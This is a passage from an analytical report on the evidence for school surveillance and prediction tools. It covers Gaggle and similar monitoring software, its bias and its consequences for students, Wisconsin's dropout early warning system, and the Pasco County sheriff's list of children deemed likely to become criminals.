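An effect of that size would be remarkable, because if half of a county's young people attended schools with Beacon, their suicide rate would have to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. Districts that buy and keep such software may also differ from others in their counseling, their wealth or how they handled the pandemic. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide*, by Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, found that returning from online to in-person school was associated with a 12% to 18% increase in teen suicides. Districts that taught online for longer had more reason to buy monitoring software, so online teaching alone could have reduced suicides in their counties in early 2021. This would not explain the whole gap, since most schools had reopened by that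 autumn. The preprint's results justify a proper trial, but they are not yet enough to conclude that Beacon prevents a quarter of youth suicides.

There is even less evidence that the software reduces violence. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing a measurable reduction. Schools can point to threats they intercepted, but most threats never lead to an attack, so intercepting a threat does not necessarily mean preventing an attack.

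### What a sound trial would compare

Researchers would need to randomize whole schools, because students write to one another and share counselors. A trial by Wasserman and colleagues shows that this is feasible. The trial, described in the review *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing*, assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries to one of three programs or a comparison group, and followed 11,110 students aged about 15 for a year.

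A trial of monitoring software should include a group of schools that spend the same money on staff instead. Vancouver's contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 over three years, about as much as one extra counselor. Such a trial would help a school board judge whether the software does more good than that counselor would, which a comparison with schools that do nothing cannot show.

The trial should take its outcomes from hospital records and confidential surveys rather than alerts, which only the monitored schools would have. Suicide deaths are too rare to be a practical outcome. If 10 in 100,000 students die by suicide each year, researchers would need to follow about 2.2 million students in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction. Suicide attempts serious enough to need treatment might affect 2% of students, so detecting the same reduction would require about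 11,000 students in each group, or somewhat more because students at the same school resemble one another. The trial should also count police visits and needless hospital stays, and ask whether students have become less willing to seek help.

Districts that plan to buy the software anyway could draw lots to decide which schools start first, and researchers could compare those schools with the ones where the software is still off. Running it in every school and hiding the alerts in half of them would show what the software misses and what happens when no one responds. But researchers would then hold messages from suicidal children and do nothing about them, the same problem that ended New Zealand's plan to score newborns.

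### Dialect, second languages and words about sexuality

Direct tests of these products for bias are scarce, and the clearest evidence concerns sexuality. Until early 2023, GoGuardian flagged any website that contained the word "lesbian". The company then removed such terms, but EFF found that the software still flagged many of the same pages for words like "sex" and "sexual". In one month at a single Texas district, GoGuardian flagged more than 75 websites with terms such as "gay" or "transgender" in their addresses. The pages included a history of Oscar Wilde and an academic paper on suicide attempts among transgender adults. Gaggle announced in early 2023 that it would stop flagging words like "gay" and "lesbian".

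EFF's figures show how software that relies on a word list can flag a student's questions about identity as a search for pornography. This mistake is more serious than most because an alert can reveal a student's sexuality to school staff or parents. The figures do not give an error rate for each group, because EFF did not count how many similar pages the software left unflagged.

GoGuardian's list also once included Spanish words such as "pico" and "huevos", and the software flagged restaurant menus that offered pico de gallo. The company says it has removed words in other languages from the Admin list. Beacon and Bark both support English and Spanish. Gaggle gives its reviewers a translation service, but this helps only after the software has flagged something. If the word lists and classifiers work poorly in Vietnamese, a desperate message in Vietnamese may never reach a reviewer. A student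 still learning English faces a similar risk, because she may describe her distress in phrases that the software does not recognize.

The evidence on dialect comes from similar classifiers, not from these products. The Pitch cites an ACLU report that found algorithms are worse at recognizing Black dialects, and that tools for detecting hate speech and bullying disproportionately flag Black users' posts. Hiding the writer's identity from the algorithm, as Gaggle says it does, cannot prevent this kind of error, because the dialect is in the words themselves.

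Research suggests that related tools also have trouble with teenagers' writing in general. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, describes classifiers that missed sexual risks while flagging ordinary talk between friends, and crisis tools that classified exaggeration as real distress. According to *Beyond the Flag* (2026), general-purpose moderation tools fail to distinguish passive thoughts of suicide from active planning. Gaggle and Beacon are built to make that distinction and may do better, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

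Vendors could cheaply test whether their software works equally well for students who write differently. They could write a few thousand messages with known meanings, some dangerous and some harmless, and have speakers of different dialects and learners of English rephrase each one. They could then report, for each group, the share of dangerous messages the software missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged. This would show whether a student's way of writing changes her chance of being falsely accused or of getting help. Overall accuracy isn't enough to show this, because software that misses distress in one dialect and wrongly flags slang in another could have the same overall accuracy as software that makes errors at the same rates in both.

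## What happens to students after an alert

When an alert reaches a school, staff decide how to respond. They may talk to the student, phone her parents, punish her or call the police. The same software error can therefore lead to a ten-minute conversation for one student and a night in a cell for another.

### An arrest in Fairview, Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School was chatting with friends through her school email account, which the school monitored with Gaggle. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she is not. One asked what she was doing on Thursday, and she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning, according to Lurye.

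The account of what happened in custody comes from her mother, Lesley Mathis, and from the family's lawsuit, which calls the girl H.M. *‘You can blame Gov. Bill Lee’* (Wadhwani, 2024) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that staff at the county's juvenile detention center strip-searched H.M., made her shower in front of a camera and asked whether she had ever had sex or an abortion. She became ill and knocked on her cell door, but nobody came. Her parents could not see her for more than 24 hours.

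A court put the girl under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Two years later, Mathis told Lurye that her daughter was doing better but was still "terrified" of meeting one of the officers who had arrested her.

Mathis calls the message "wrong" and "stupid", and she blames software that picks up words without their context. But the adults involved could have checked the context themselves. The rest of the chat, which Mathis later obtained, showed the teasing and the question about Thursday.

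H.M.'s family and the family of a 14-year-old boy from another school in the district sued the school system and the governor in 2024. The school board disputes their claims and, according to the nonprofit news organization ProPublica, argued that state law required officials to suspend H.M. and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. In November 2024, Judge Aleta Trauger wrote that this reading of the law "leads to absurdity" and asked what the board would have done if H.M. had threatened to cast a magical killing spell. She let the case go ahead because the families had a "plausible claim" that the suspensions violated their children's right to due process. She did not decide whether the allegations are true. ProPublica wrote about the case again in April 2026 and reported no later ruling or settlement.

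### How law and school policy shape the response

Tennessee's 2023 "zero tolerance" law required districts to expel for a year any student who made a threat of mass violence. Wadhwani reports that the law defined such a threat as speech that a "reasonable person" could conclude would lead to the death or serious injury of two or more people. Schools also had to report every such threat to the police immediately, and an administrator who didn't could face a misdemeanor charge. A principal who recognized a remark as a joke therefore risked being charged for not reporting it. After police arrested the 14-year-old boy, his principal told his parents, "We don't think of you as a threat," according to the complaint.

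That boy's case concerned things he had allegedly said aloud, so the law could be applied without software. In Chattanooga, a charter school paid $100,000 to settle a suit over the arrest of an autistic 11-year-old whom other students had reported. ProPublica reported that at least 519 students statewide, the youngest aged seven, were charged with threatening mass violence in the 2023–24 school year, up from 442 the year before. The count does not show how many cases began with an alert. In Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga, school officials had labeled most of the incidents "low level". The students arrested there were disproportionately Black and disproportionately disabled.

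After a shooter attacked the Covenant School in Nashville in 2023, Tennessee legislators responded by making threats of mass violence a felony the following year. State senator Ferrell Haile argued in 2025 that police and prosecutors, not principals or counselors, should judge whether a threat is credible. He had a point, since police can find out whether a student has access to a gun much more easily than a principal can. However, some counties were charging students even over threats that officials did not find credible, as Haile himself later complained.

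Haile changed his position after hearing about a fifth grader with a disability in his own district. A school police officer had told the child's family that he did not want to make an arrest but the law required it. The senator then co-wrote a bill that passed both chambers with no floor votes against it. Since July 1, 2026, people have had to report only credible threats. The Tennessee Department of Education's *2026 Legislative Report* (2026) explains that a threat is credible if it causes someone to reasonably expect an act of mass violence. Under this rule, Fairview's staff could probably have dealt with H.M.'s message themselves. But ProPublica notes that the police still do not have to consider whether a threat is credible before they arrest or charge a child.

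Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the Fairview school system had not used the software as intended. He wished the schools had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". His account of the product's purpose is reasonable, but Tennessee law at the time gave schools little freedom to use it that way.

Schools in Vancouver, Washington, also use Gaggle and often respond much more mildly. A counselor there told Bryan and Lurye about getting three or four alerts a month, and said the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases. Bryn Foster, a student at the district's arts school, had to go to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad that the school was being careful, but that it could be "a bit much". The two cases are not perfectly comparable, because a story is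 easier to recognize as harmless than a sentence about killing people, but in both cases Gaggle passed violent words on to the school.

Better software would not prevent every arrest of this kind. In September 2025, a 15-year-old in Volusia County, Florida, was arrested on felony charges after Gaggle flagged a shooting threat the student had written on a school laptop. The student reportedly said that the threat was not serious. The AI Incident Database's *Gaggle* page, which collects reports of such cases, notes that the system seemed to work as designed. Schools buy the software to find written threats like this one, but only a person who talks to the student can learn whether the threat was serious.

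A fast response makes such a conversation less likely. At the Florida school where Lightspeed detected a threat that two students had typed and deleted, a student journalist said the two were "taken away like five minutes later". Responding that quickly could stop an attack, but it leaves little time to find out what the students meant. Other school software raises the same problem. Four Black teenagers in Baltimore County, Maryland, are suing after a camera system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun and armed police came, according to KASE 100.7's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026).

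### Involuntary examinations in Polk County, Florida

In Polk County, officers told the school board that the district's safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which had led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Florida's Baker Act allows a police officer, judge, doctor or mental health professional to order an involuntary psychiatric examination of a person who seems to pose a danger to themselves or others.

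The 72 cases are about one in seven of the 500 alerts, but probably a smaller share of everything Gaggle sent. The district has more than 100,000 students, so 500 alerts in four years come to a little over one per 1,000 students a year. In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged about 100 of every 1,000 students in one year. Most likely, the Polk safety program received only the more serious alerts, or Gaggle covered only some of the students.

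The software also accounts for a small share of the Baker Act cases among students, if earlier numbers are a guide. According to Bay News 9's *Data* (2019), authorities took 258 Polk County students into custody under the act in the 2018–19 school year, twice as many as in earlier years. The sheriff attributed the increase to law enforcement learning of more threats. Gaggle's 72 cases average 18 a year, or 7% of the 2018–19 figure. NextSteps' *4.8K Florida students Baker Act-ed last school year*, a digest of education news, reports about 4,800 student cases statewide in the first year Florida collected such data.

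These numbers don't show how many of the 72 students needed to go to a hospital. Some may have been about to attempt suicide, and the alert may have saved their lives. Others may have written something in anger that an officer took literally. The number of examinations measures the authorities' decisions, much as the number of removals does in child protection.

Knowing how many students the hospitals admitted would also not show whether force was needed. Doctors may have sent home a student who had been in real danger the night before, or admitted one who would have gone willingly with her parents. It would help to know how many of the 72 were already seeing a therapist, whether anyone had offered them voluntary care first, and how they were doing six months later. The same information about the other 430 or so alerts would show whether the district had used force too often or had overlooked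 students in danger.

The examination can do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember it as "a really traumatic and damaging experience" that did not help them. A child who expects to leave school in a police car may be less willing to tell a counselor about suicidal thoughts the next time. But these harms have to be weighed against the possible death of a child whom nobody examined, so the figures don't show whether the district should keep or end the practice.

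Under district policy, threats of violence go to the police whether or not software is involved. The School Board of Polk County's *Reports of Suspicious Activity and Potential Threats to Schools* requires all employees to report potential threats promptly to local public safety agencies. In FOX 13 News' *24 Polk County students arrested for written threats*, the sheriff counted 42 arrests for written threats against schools in 2023–24 and 24 in the first 28 days of the next school year. He credited most of the arrests to Fortify Florida, an app students use to report what they have seen or heard.

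### Who gets into trouble

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights and privacy online, has surveyed students, parents and teachers about monitoring since 2020. Its surveys are the main national evidence on what follows an alert. In the 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had led to discipline, and 54% to a counseling referral, according to Education Week (2022). CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) reports that when asked about the purposes of monitoring, 70% of teachers named discipline, 47% mental health crises and 45% threats to others.

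CDT asks about monitoring in general, which includes software that lets a teacher see every screen in the classroom as well as alerts about suicide or violence. Some of the discipline will have been for things like playing games during a math lesson. These answers therefore don't show that a student who writes about suicide is more likely to be punished than to get help from a counselor.

*Off Task* (2023), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), describes discipline, the outing of students and contact with the police as "regular outcomes" of monitoring. CDT's 2023 survey covered 1,029 high school students, 1,005 teachers and 1,018 parents. LGBTQ+ students and students with disabilities were more likely than others to report discipline because of monitoring. According to Education Week (2023), special education teachers and teachers at schools that receive federal Title I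 money for low-income students were more likely to know of a student whom the police had contacted because of an alert.

Several things could explain these differences. The software may flag some groups more often by mistake, as it did when word lists included "gay" and "lesbian". Students in some groups may be in distress more often and write about it, or staff may punish them more harshly for the same words. Elizabeth Laird of CDT told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that schools sometimes discipline students for how they react to an alert instead of for what they wrote. A frightened or autistic student may handle a meeting about the alert badly even if the message was harmless.

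A whole staff room may know about one arrest, so the share of respondents who know of a student contacted by the police doesn't measure how often this happens. Similarly, 13% of students said in 2022 that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. If each student would hear about an outing among 30 classmates, 13% would answer yes even if monitoring had outed only about one student in 220 (1 − (219/220)³¹ ≈ 13%), though that would still be a large number of students nationally. Comparisons between groups are also less precise than the overall figures. The margin of error from chance alone is about 3 percentage points for all 1,029 students, but about 7 for a group a fifth of that size.

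Income affects which students schools monitor. In 2021, 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on students' own devices, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). A student with only a school Chromebook has to write about her troubles where the school can read it or not write at all. If her family can afford a laptop, she can write on that instead, provided she does not log in to her school account.

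*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the most recent survey, which covers the 2024–25 school year and includes 1,030 students, 806 teachers and 1,017 parents. It concludes that monitoring remains "ubiquitous" and that its harms "persist". Of the students surveyed, 42% said that they or a friend had talked to an AI chatbot for mental health support. Products such as Beacon now scan the kind of private writing that these conversations contain.

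### Private writing that other people read

The Vancouver district accidentally exposed student writing that Gaggle had flagged. Reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press had asked for records on the kinds of content Gaggle flagged, and school officials sent them links to Gaggle's screenshots without realizing that no password protected the files. Anyone with the links could open almost 3,500 documents that still had the students' names on them.

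The students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction, bullying and eating disorders. The files included poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. The district apologized. Gaggle changed its system so that after 72 hours only people with a Gaggle account can open a screenshot. The company says the links must work without a login until then, because school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night. A forgotten password could delay help for a suicidal child, but without a login, anyone who is mistakenly sent the link can open the screenshot until the 72 hours are up.

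An alert can also reveal a student's secret when the system works as planned. Bryan and Lurye found that at least six of the Vancouver students may have been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. In an online survey whose creator had promised confidentiality, another student described racist bullying and slurs against transgender people.

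In Durham, North Carolina, most staff surveyed during a trial of Gaggle that began in 2021 found it helpful. But an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. A school that learns of self-harm has good reason to tell the parents, who may need to lock up medicines or find a doctor. It could often do so without showing them the message, which may give reasons for the distress that the student has not shared at home.

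Glenn Thompson, a Durham student, described a different breach of trust. A teacher had promised confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and Gaggle then alerted officials to something a classmate had written. Thompson said neither the class nor the teacher knew about the trial. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle because it did not think the benefits were worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

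Some students respond to monitoring by censoring themselves. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, including questions about her period, after she learned about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Her father had asked whether she could use her own laptop, but the district refused. CDT also reports, based on its surveys, that monitoring discourages students from expressing themselves. Self-censorship is hard to measure because it produces no alerts. If troubled students stopped writing, there would be fewer alerts, which would look like an improvement.

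### When an alert brings help

Some alerts have led to arrests, but others have worked as intended, although schools have a reason to publicize the successes and privacy rules make them hard to check. The counselor in Neosho, Missouri, went to a student's home because of an alert and found the student with pills on the table. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, credit Gaggle with catching dozens of serious threats, and school board member Anne Costello defended it as a "trade for the greater good".

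The most common benefit is probably that parents learn their child is struggling. The Vancouver counselor said that families often do not know: "We open that door for that help." Parents who learn that their daughter has written about killing herself can take her to a doctor, which a school cannot do on its own. Even a false alarm can be useful, according to Chele Pierce, a counselor at Vancouver's Skyview High School, because it gives her a reason to meet a student she does not know. That is plausible if the meeting is friendly, but a search or a suspension would make it harder to build a relationship with the student.

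Administrators also worry about what would happen if they did not monitor students. Patterson compares unmonitored school accounts to a playground without fences or adults, and says a school will be "held liable" if a student makes a threat on its computers and the school does nothing. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems argues that alerts help understaffed schools find bullying, self-harm and abuse early enough to be "proactive rather than punitive". For a counselor responsible for hundreds of students, an imperfect list of those who may be in trouble can be better than waiting for students to ask for help.

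Many parents accept this reasoning. In CDT's survey for the 2021–22 school year, 63% of both parents and students said that the potential benefits of monitoring outweighed the risks, although support had declined by 2023. Bryn Foster's mother, Dacia, was upset to learn of the Vancouver release. But she also wanted to avoid a shooting or a suicide at the school, and she pointed out that she had little choice other than to take her daughter out of the school.

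An alert helps only if the adults who receive it respond well. Owasso's schools received nearly 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. During that school year, Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student in the district, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Those families had told the district directly, so a lack of information was not the main problem.

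Students can also use monitoring to ask for help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to a staff member. "It was, in essence, that student's way of asking for help," said Susan Enfield, the former superintendent. Zoe Reiland, by contrast, stopped writing because she knew adults might read her words. What students expect those adults to do may matter as much as the monitoring itself. If a school tells students who reads the alerts and when it calls the police, some may use the software to seek help, but those who fear what will happen have a reason to write somewhere else.

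## School records used to predict dropout and crime: Wisconsin and Pasco County

Schools keep records of absences, suspensions, grades, test scores and changes of school, which can be used to make predictions about students. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used such records to estimate which students would not finish high school on time. In Pasco County, Florida, near Tampa, the sheriff's office combined school records with histories of child abuse to list children who might become criminals.

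In a federal survey, 52% of respondents said they had some kind of early warning system for dropout by the 2014–15 school year. Many of these systems grew out of research on a few simple signs, such as poor attendance, bad behavior and failed courses. Wisconsin instead built a predictive risk model, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS).

### How Wisconsin scored students

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction scored students in grades 6 through 9, using data from the previous school year. Its online guide, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results in English and math. The model also used demographic data and the student's school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 40 variables,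 including race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch.

As a proxy for dropout, the system predicted whether a student would graduate within four years of starting high school, so a student who took five years counted the same as one who left for good. Each year, the department fitted a new model for each grade to the five most recent classes whose outcomes it knew. For example, the model for eighth graders in 2020–21 used data on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

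The score ran from 0 to 100 and estimated the student's chance of graduating on time, so a low score meant high risk. The department turned it into a label by adding and subtracting a margin of error, usually about 3 points:

high risk: score + margin < 78.5

low risk: score − margin > 78.5

Everyone in between was at moderate risk. With a margin of 3, a score of 75 meant high risk, 80 moderate and 82 low. Schools could choose a different threshold.

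High school counselors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction advised schools to start with the high-risk group and described the score as a starting point for inquiry. Its dashboard also rated attendance, behavior, mobility and test results separately, since a school might be able to change those. The department's *Early Warning Systems* gives the example of a high-risk student with low attendance, whom the school could put in a program to improve attendance. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what schools should do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

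### How often the labels were right

Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with what happened to them later:

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | About 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | About 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | About 83% | Nearly 97% |

The model clearly sorted students by risk, with an AUC of 0.80, though an earlier study had led the state to expect 0.86. But about seven in ten students labeled high risk graduated on time, as did roughly three in four of those labeled either high or moderate risk. By these figures, the high-risk label covered only about half of the students who did not graduate on time.

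The scores also made students' prospects look much worse than they were. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time, but about 80% of nonwhite students with that score did so. White students with a score of only about 35 graduated on time at the same 80% rate. A counselor who worked through a list from the lowest score upward would therefore reach a white student before a nonwhite student who was equally likely to graduate on time.

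The department's own 2021 review pointed to a different racial problem. *False Alarm*, an April 2023 investigation by The Markup, reported that the review had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Both results can be true if the review measured the share of each group's eventual graduates that the system had flagged, because that share also depends on how many students in the group get low scores. As with Allegheny's scores, which problem matters more depends on whether the label brings useful help or mainly lowers teachers' expectations.

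### What happened on either side of the cutoff

Students labeled high risk were already in more difficulty than others, so a simple comparison of graduation rates cannot show whether the label helped them. Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoff instead. Suppose one student's score plus margin comes to 78.4 and another's to 78.6. They have almost the same chance of graduating, but the software labels one high risk and the other moderate. If schools act on the labels, the student at 78.4 should get more help and be more likely to graduate:

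effect of the label = graduation rate just below the cutoff − graduation rate just above it

The researchers studied students within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged in to the dashboard at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Students on the two sides were similar in attendance, race and family income, so which of them received the label was close to random.

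Labeling students high risk instead of moderate risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labeling them moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Five points would be a large benefit, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. When the researchers included students within two points of the cutoff, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points.

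The result suggests that the label did not badly discourage students near the cutoff, since that would probably have lowered their graduation rate by more than 2 points. However, the test could have missed a benefit, because a school that set its own threshold or looked at the scores instead of the labels would have treated students just above and just below the cutoff alike. The test also cannot show whether the system helped students far from the cutoff, such as one with a score of 30.

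Randomized trials of other early warning systems have also shown little benefit. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial followed students long enough to determine whether the systems affected graduation.

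### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed to score individual students. They trained one model on all the state's data on each student and another only on data about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per student. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group from the school and district model.

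The gap is small because Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by race and income. Students at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of students who leave without a diploma. More than two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in places with a different pattern, such as New York City.

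They argue that the state could do as much good by sending help to whole schools. Whether that is right depends on how the help works, as a calculation for 1,000 students chosen by each model shows:

| | Full model | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Would not graduate on time without help | 390 | 320 |
| Extra graduates if help adds 5 points to every student's chance | 50 | 50 |
| Extra graduates if help succeeds with one in five who would otherwise fail | 78 | 64 |

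Perdomo and colleagues make the assumption in the middle row, under which the full model's extra accuracy produces no additional graduates, compared with 14 under the assumption in the last row. They say their assumption may even overrate the full model, because the students chosen based on their school and district had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help.

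Targeting schools also allows remedies such as smaller classes and better buildings, which a student's individual score cannot direct. Its main weakness is that it overlooks struggling students in successful districts. It also gives a counselor no way to choose among the ninth graders in her own school, which is what counselors used DEWS for. Perdomo and colleagues kept their conclusions in the version they published in 2025.

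Some students held similar views. One who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side said in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state should use its data to "improve the environment" in places like that instead of labeling children.

### Accurate predictions and no remedy

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's grades does not improve them unless someone acts on the prediction, for example by providing a tutor or money. Wisconsin did not collect data on what schools did, so nobody can say whether the labels led to no help or to help that did not work. The remedy depends on which happened, because a school that ignores the scores may need more counselors, while a school that responds with an ineffective program needs a better one.

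About 7,150 students in each grade (11% of roughly 65,000) get a high-risk label. If the label really raised each student's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, about 360 more would graduate on time each year, which would be a worthwhile benefit. Doubling the effect of the help would double that number. A more accurate model would add far fewer graduates and, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumption, none. This is a good reason to fund tests of tutoring, mentoring or attendance programs before funding a better model.

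A prediction is still useful when a school has a program that works but too few places in it. Even then, as with repeat investigations in Colorado, the students at highest risk may not be the ones who would gain most. A student who has missed half the year because of a serious illness may need much more than a weekly tutor, while one who is failing a single course might graduate with a tutor's help. A state could find out who gains most by offering the places by lottery among flagged students, then comparing the graduation rates of those who were and weren't offered one across the range of scores. Wisconsin could have done this at some point in about ten years, since it had the scores and more students than it could help.

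### Wisconsin withdraws the scores

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction defended DEWS after The Markup's investigation. It told PBS Wisconsin in May 2023 that the system used the past to predict the future in order to "change course in the present". Five months later, the department told districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS and a similar system that predicted college readiness. It removed both sets of scores on October 12, 2023. The department wrote that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and it advised districts to use local data in the meantime. The letter did not mention accuracy or race. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of the systems.

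Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate later reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to In Business Madison's *Wisconsin high school graduation rates increase*. That class started high school in 2021, when counselors could still see the scores, so the record is not evidence that schools do just as well without them.

### Pasco County's list of 420 children

In late 2020, the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the Pasco Sheriff's Office kept a list of schoolchildren who it thought could "fall into a life of crime". There were 420 names on it, from middle and high schools with more than 30,000 students. The office described its method in an internal handbook, Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018). It combined three sets of records:

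| Source | Information about the child |
|---|---|
| School district | Grades, attendance and discipline |
| State child welfare database | Abuse, neglect and violence witnessed at home |
| Sheriff's own files | Custody disputes, running away, curfew violations, drugs or alcohol, friendships |

The system rated each child in 16 categories as "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical". A child was rated "at risk" for one D on a report card, three absences in a quarter, a history of abuse or neglect, or a parent who had gone to prison. The manual's other risk factors included "low intelligence" and being "socio-economically deprived", according to EFF. Far more than 420 of the 30,000 students must have had a D or three absences, so the office must have required more than one "at risk" rating to put a child on the list. The published criteria do not show how it made the final choice.

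Nobody has published a test of the list's accuracy. Researchers could count the Wisconsin model's mistakes because it predicted a defined event, but "a life of crime" has no date or definition. To defend the list, the sheriff's office cited a 2015 study that linked multiple childhood traumas to serious violent offending. Such a link can be real and still be nearly useless for identifying individuals, because so few children become serious offenders. Even if trauma tripled a 1% risk, 97 of every 100 traumatized children on a list would not become serious offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose own research the manual cites, told the Tampa Bay Times that using childhood trauma to make predictions about individuals "flies in the face of the science".

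The ratings also reflected earlier unequal treatment. Black students and students with disabilities in Pasco County were twice as likely as others to be suspended or referred to the police. A child with a disciplinary record could draw more attention from the deputy at school, get into trouble again and receive a worse rating the next year.

### Who knew, and what deputies did

The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents. The school superintendent, Kurt Browning, and two high school principals said they had not known the office used school data this way. Browning was not concerned when a reporter described it to him. He later pointed to the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and said that sharing information could save lives. That is a good reason to tell police about a student who seems dangerous, but a much weaker reason to give them every student's grades.

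The list went to a juvenile intelligence analyst and to the deputies stationed in schools. The district paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year for those deputies. The sheriff's office said the analyst and deputies used the list only to offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes for children in need. It also said the list was meant to find students at risk of self-harm, drug use or becoming victims. The manual mentions none of those aims. It encourages school deputies to use their relationships with students to find "the seeds of criminal activity" and to gather information for investigations. One deputy earned praise in a performance review for filing nearly two dozen reports on encounters with at-risk children.

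In the summer of 2011, soon after the sheriff's office began identifying at-risk children, its school deputies made hundreds of home visits to them. The deputies offered support, but they also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken probation or curfew. Families did not know who was on the later list, so it is difficult to establish how the list changed deputies' treatment of any one child.

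### How the program and the lawsuit ended

The Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, concluded in December 2020 that the Pasco County sheriff's office had used student records unlawfully and in breach of its contract with the school board (*U.S. Department of Education Opens an Investigation into Pasco County's Predictive Policing*). In January 2021, the chairman of the House education committee asked for a federal investigation (letter posted by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats). The Department of Education opened one in April 2021 (Associated Press, *Federal investigators to probe Florida school policing plan*, 2021). It does not appear to have published a result.

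On May 4, 2021, the school board voted unanimously to end school deputies' access to grades, attendance, discipline and the district's own early warning system. The joint announcement, Pasco County Schools' *Pasco Schools and Sheriff's Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing is Approved* (2021), says one analyst would keep access to student information for threat assessments. Staff at the sheriff's crime center could still open records other than grades in an emergency. The sheriff's office had to log who opened a record and why. In the same announcement, Sheriff Chris Nocco said his deputies had "never relied on grades, attendance or school discipline" to label a child a future criminal, which seems inconsistent with his office's manual.

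The PASCO Coalition, an alliance of civil rights and privacy groups, objected that the agreement did not deal with the data the sheriff already had. It asked officials to erase the list and notify every family on it. Neither the 2021 announcement nor the later lawsuit settlement commits the sheriff to either step.

That lawsuit, *Taylor v. Nocco*, concerned a separate program for "prolific offenders". The sheriff's office chose them mainly for their criminal histories and associates, not their schoolwork. Most were adults, but about one in ten were teenagers. Deputies visited their homes repeatedly, sometimes at night, and wrote tickets for things like overgrown grass, according to McGrory and Bedi (2020) in *Pasco's sheriff created a futuristic program to stop crime before it happens*. A former deputy said the instructions were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

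Four people, some of them parents of targeted children, sued in March 2021. A year later, the judge dismissed their equal protection claim but let other claims continue, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. In 2022, a spokeswoman for the sheriff said the office's approach had reduced crime and that the office would "not apologize". In 2023, the office told the court that it was phasing out the offender list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

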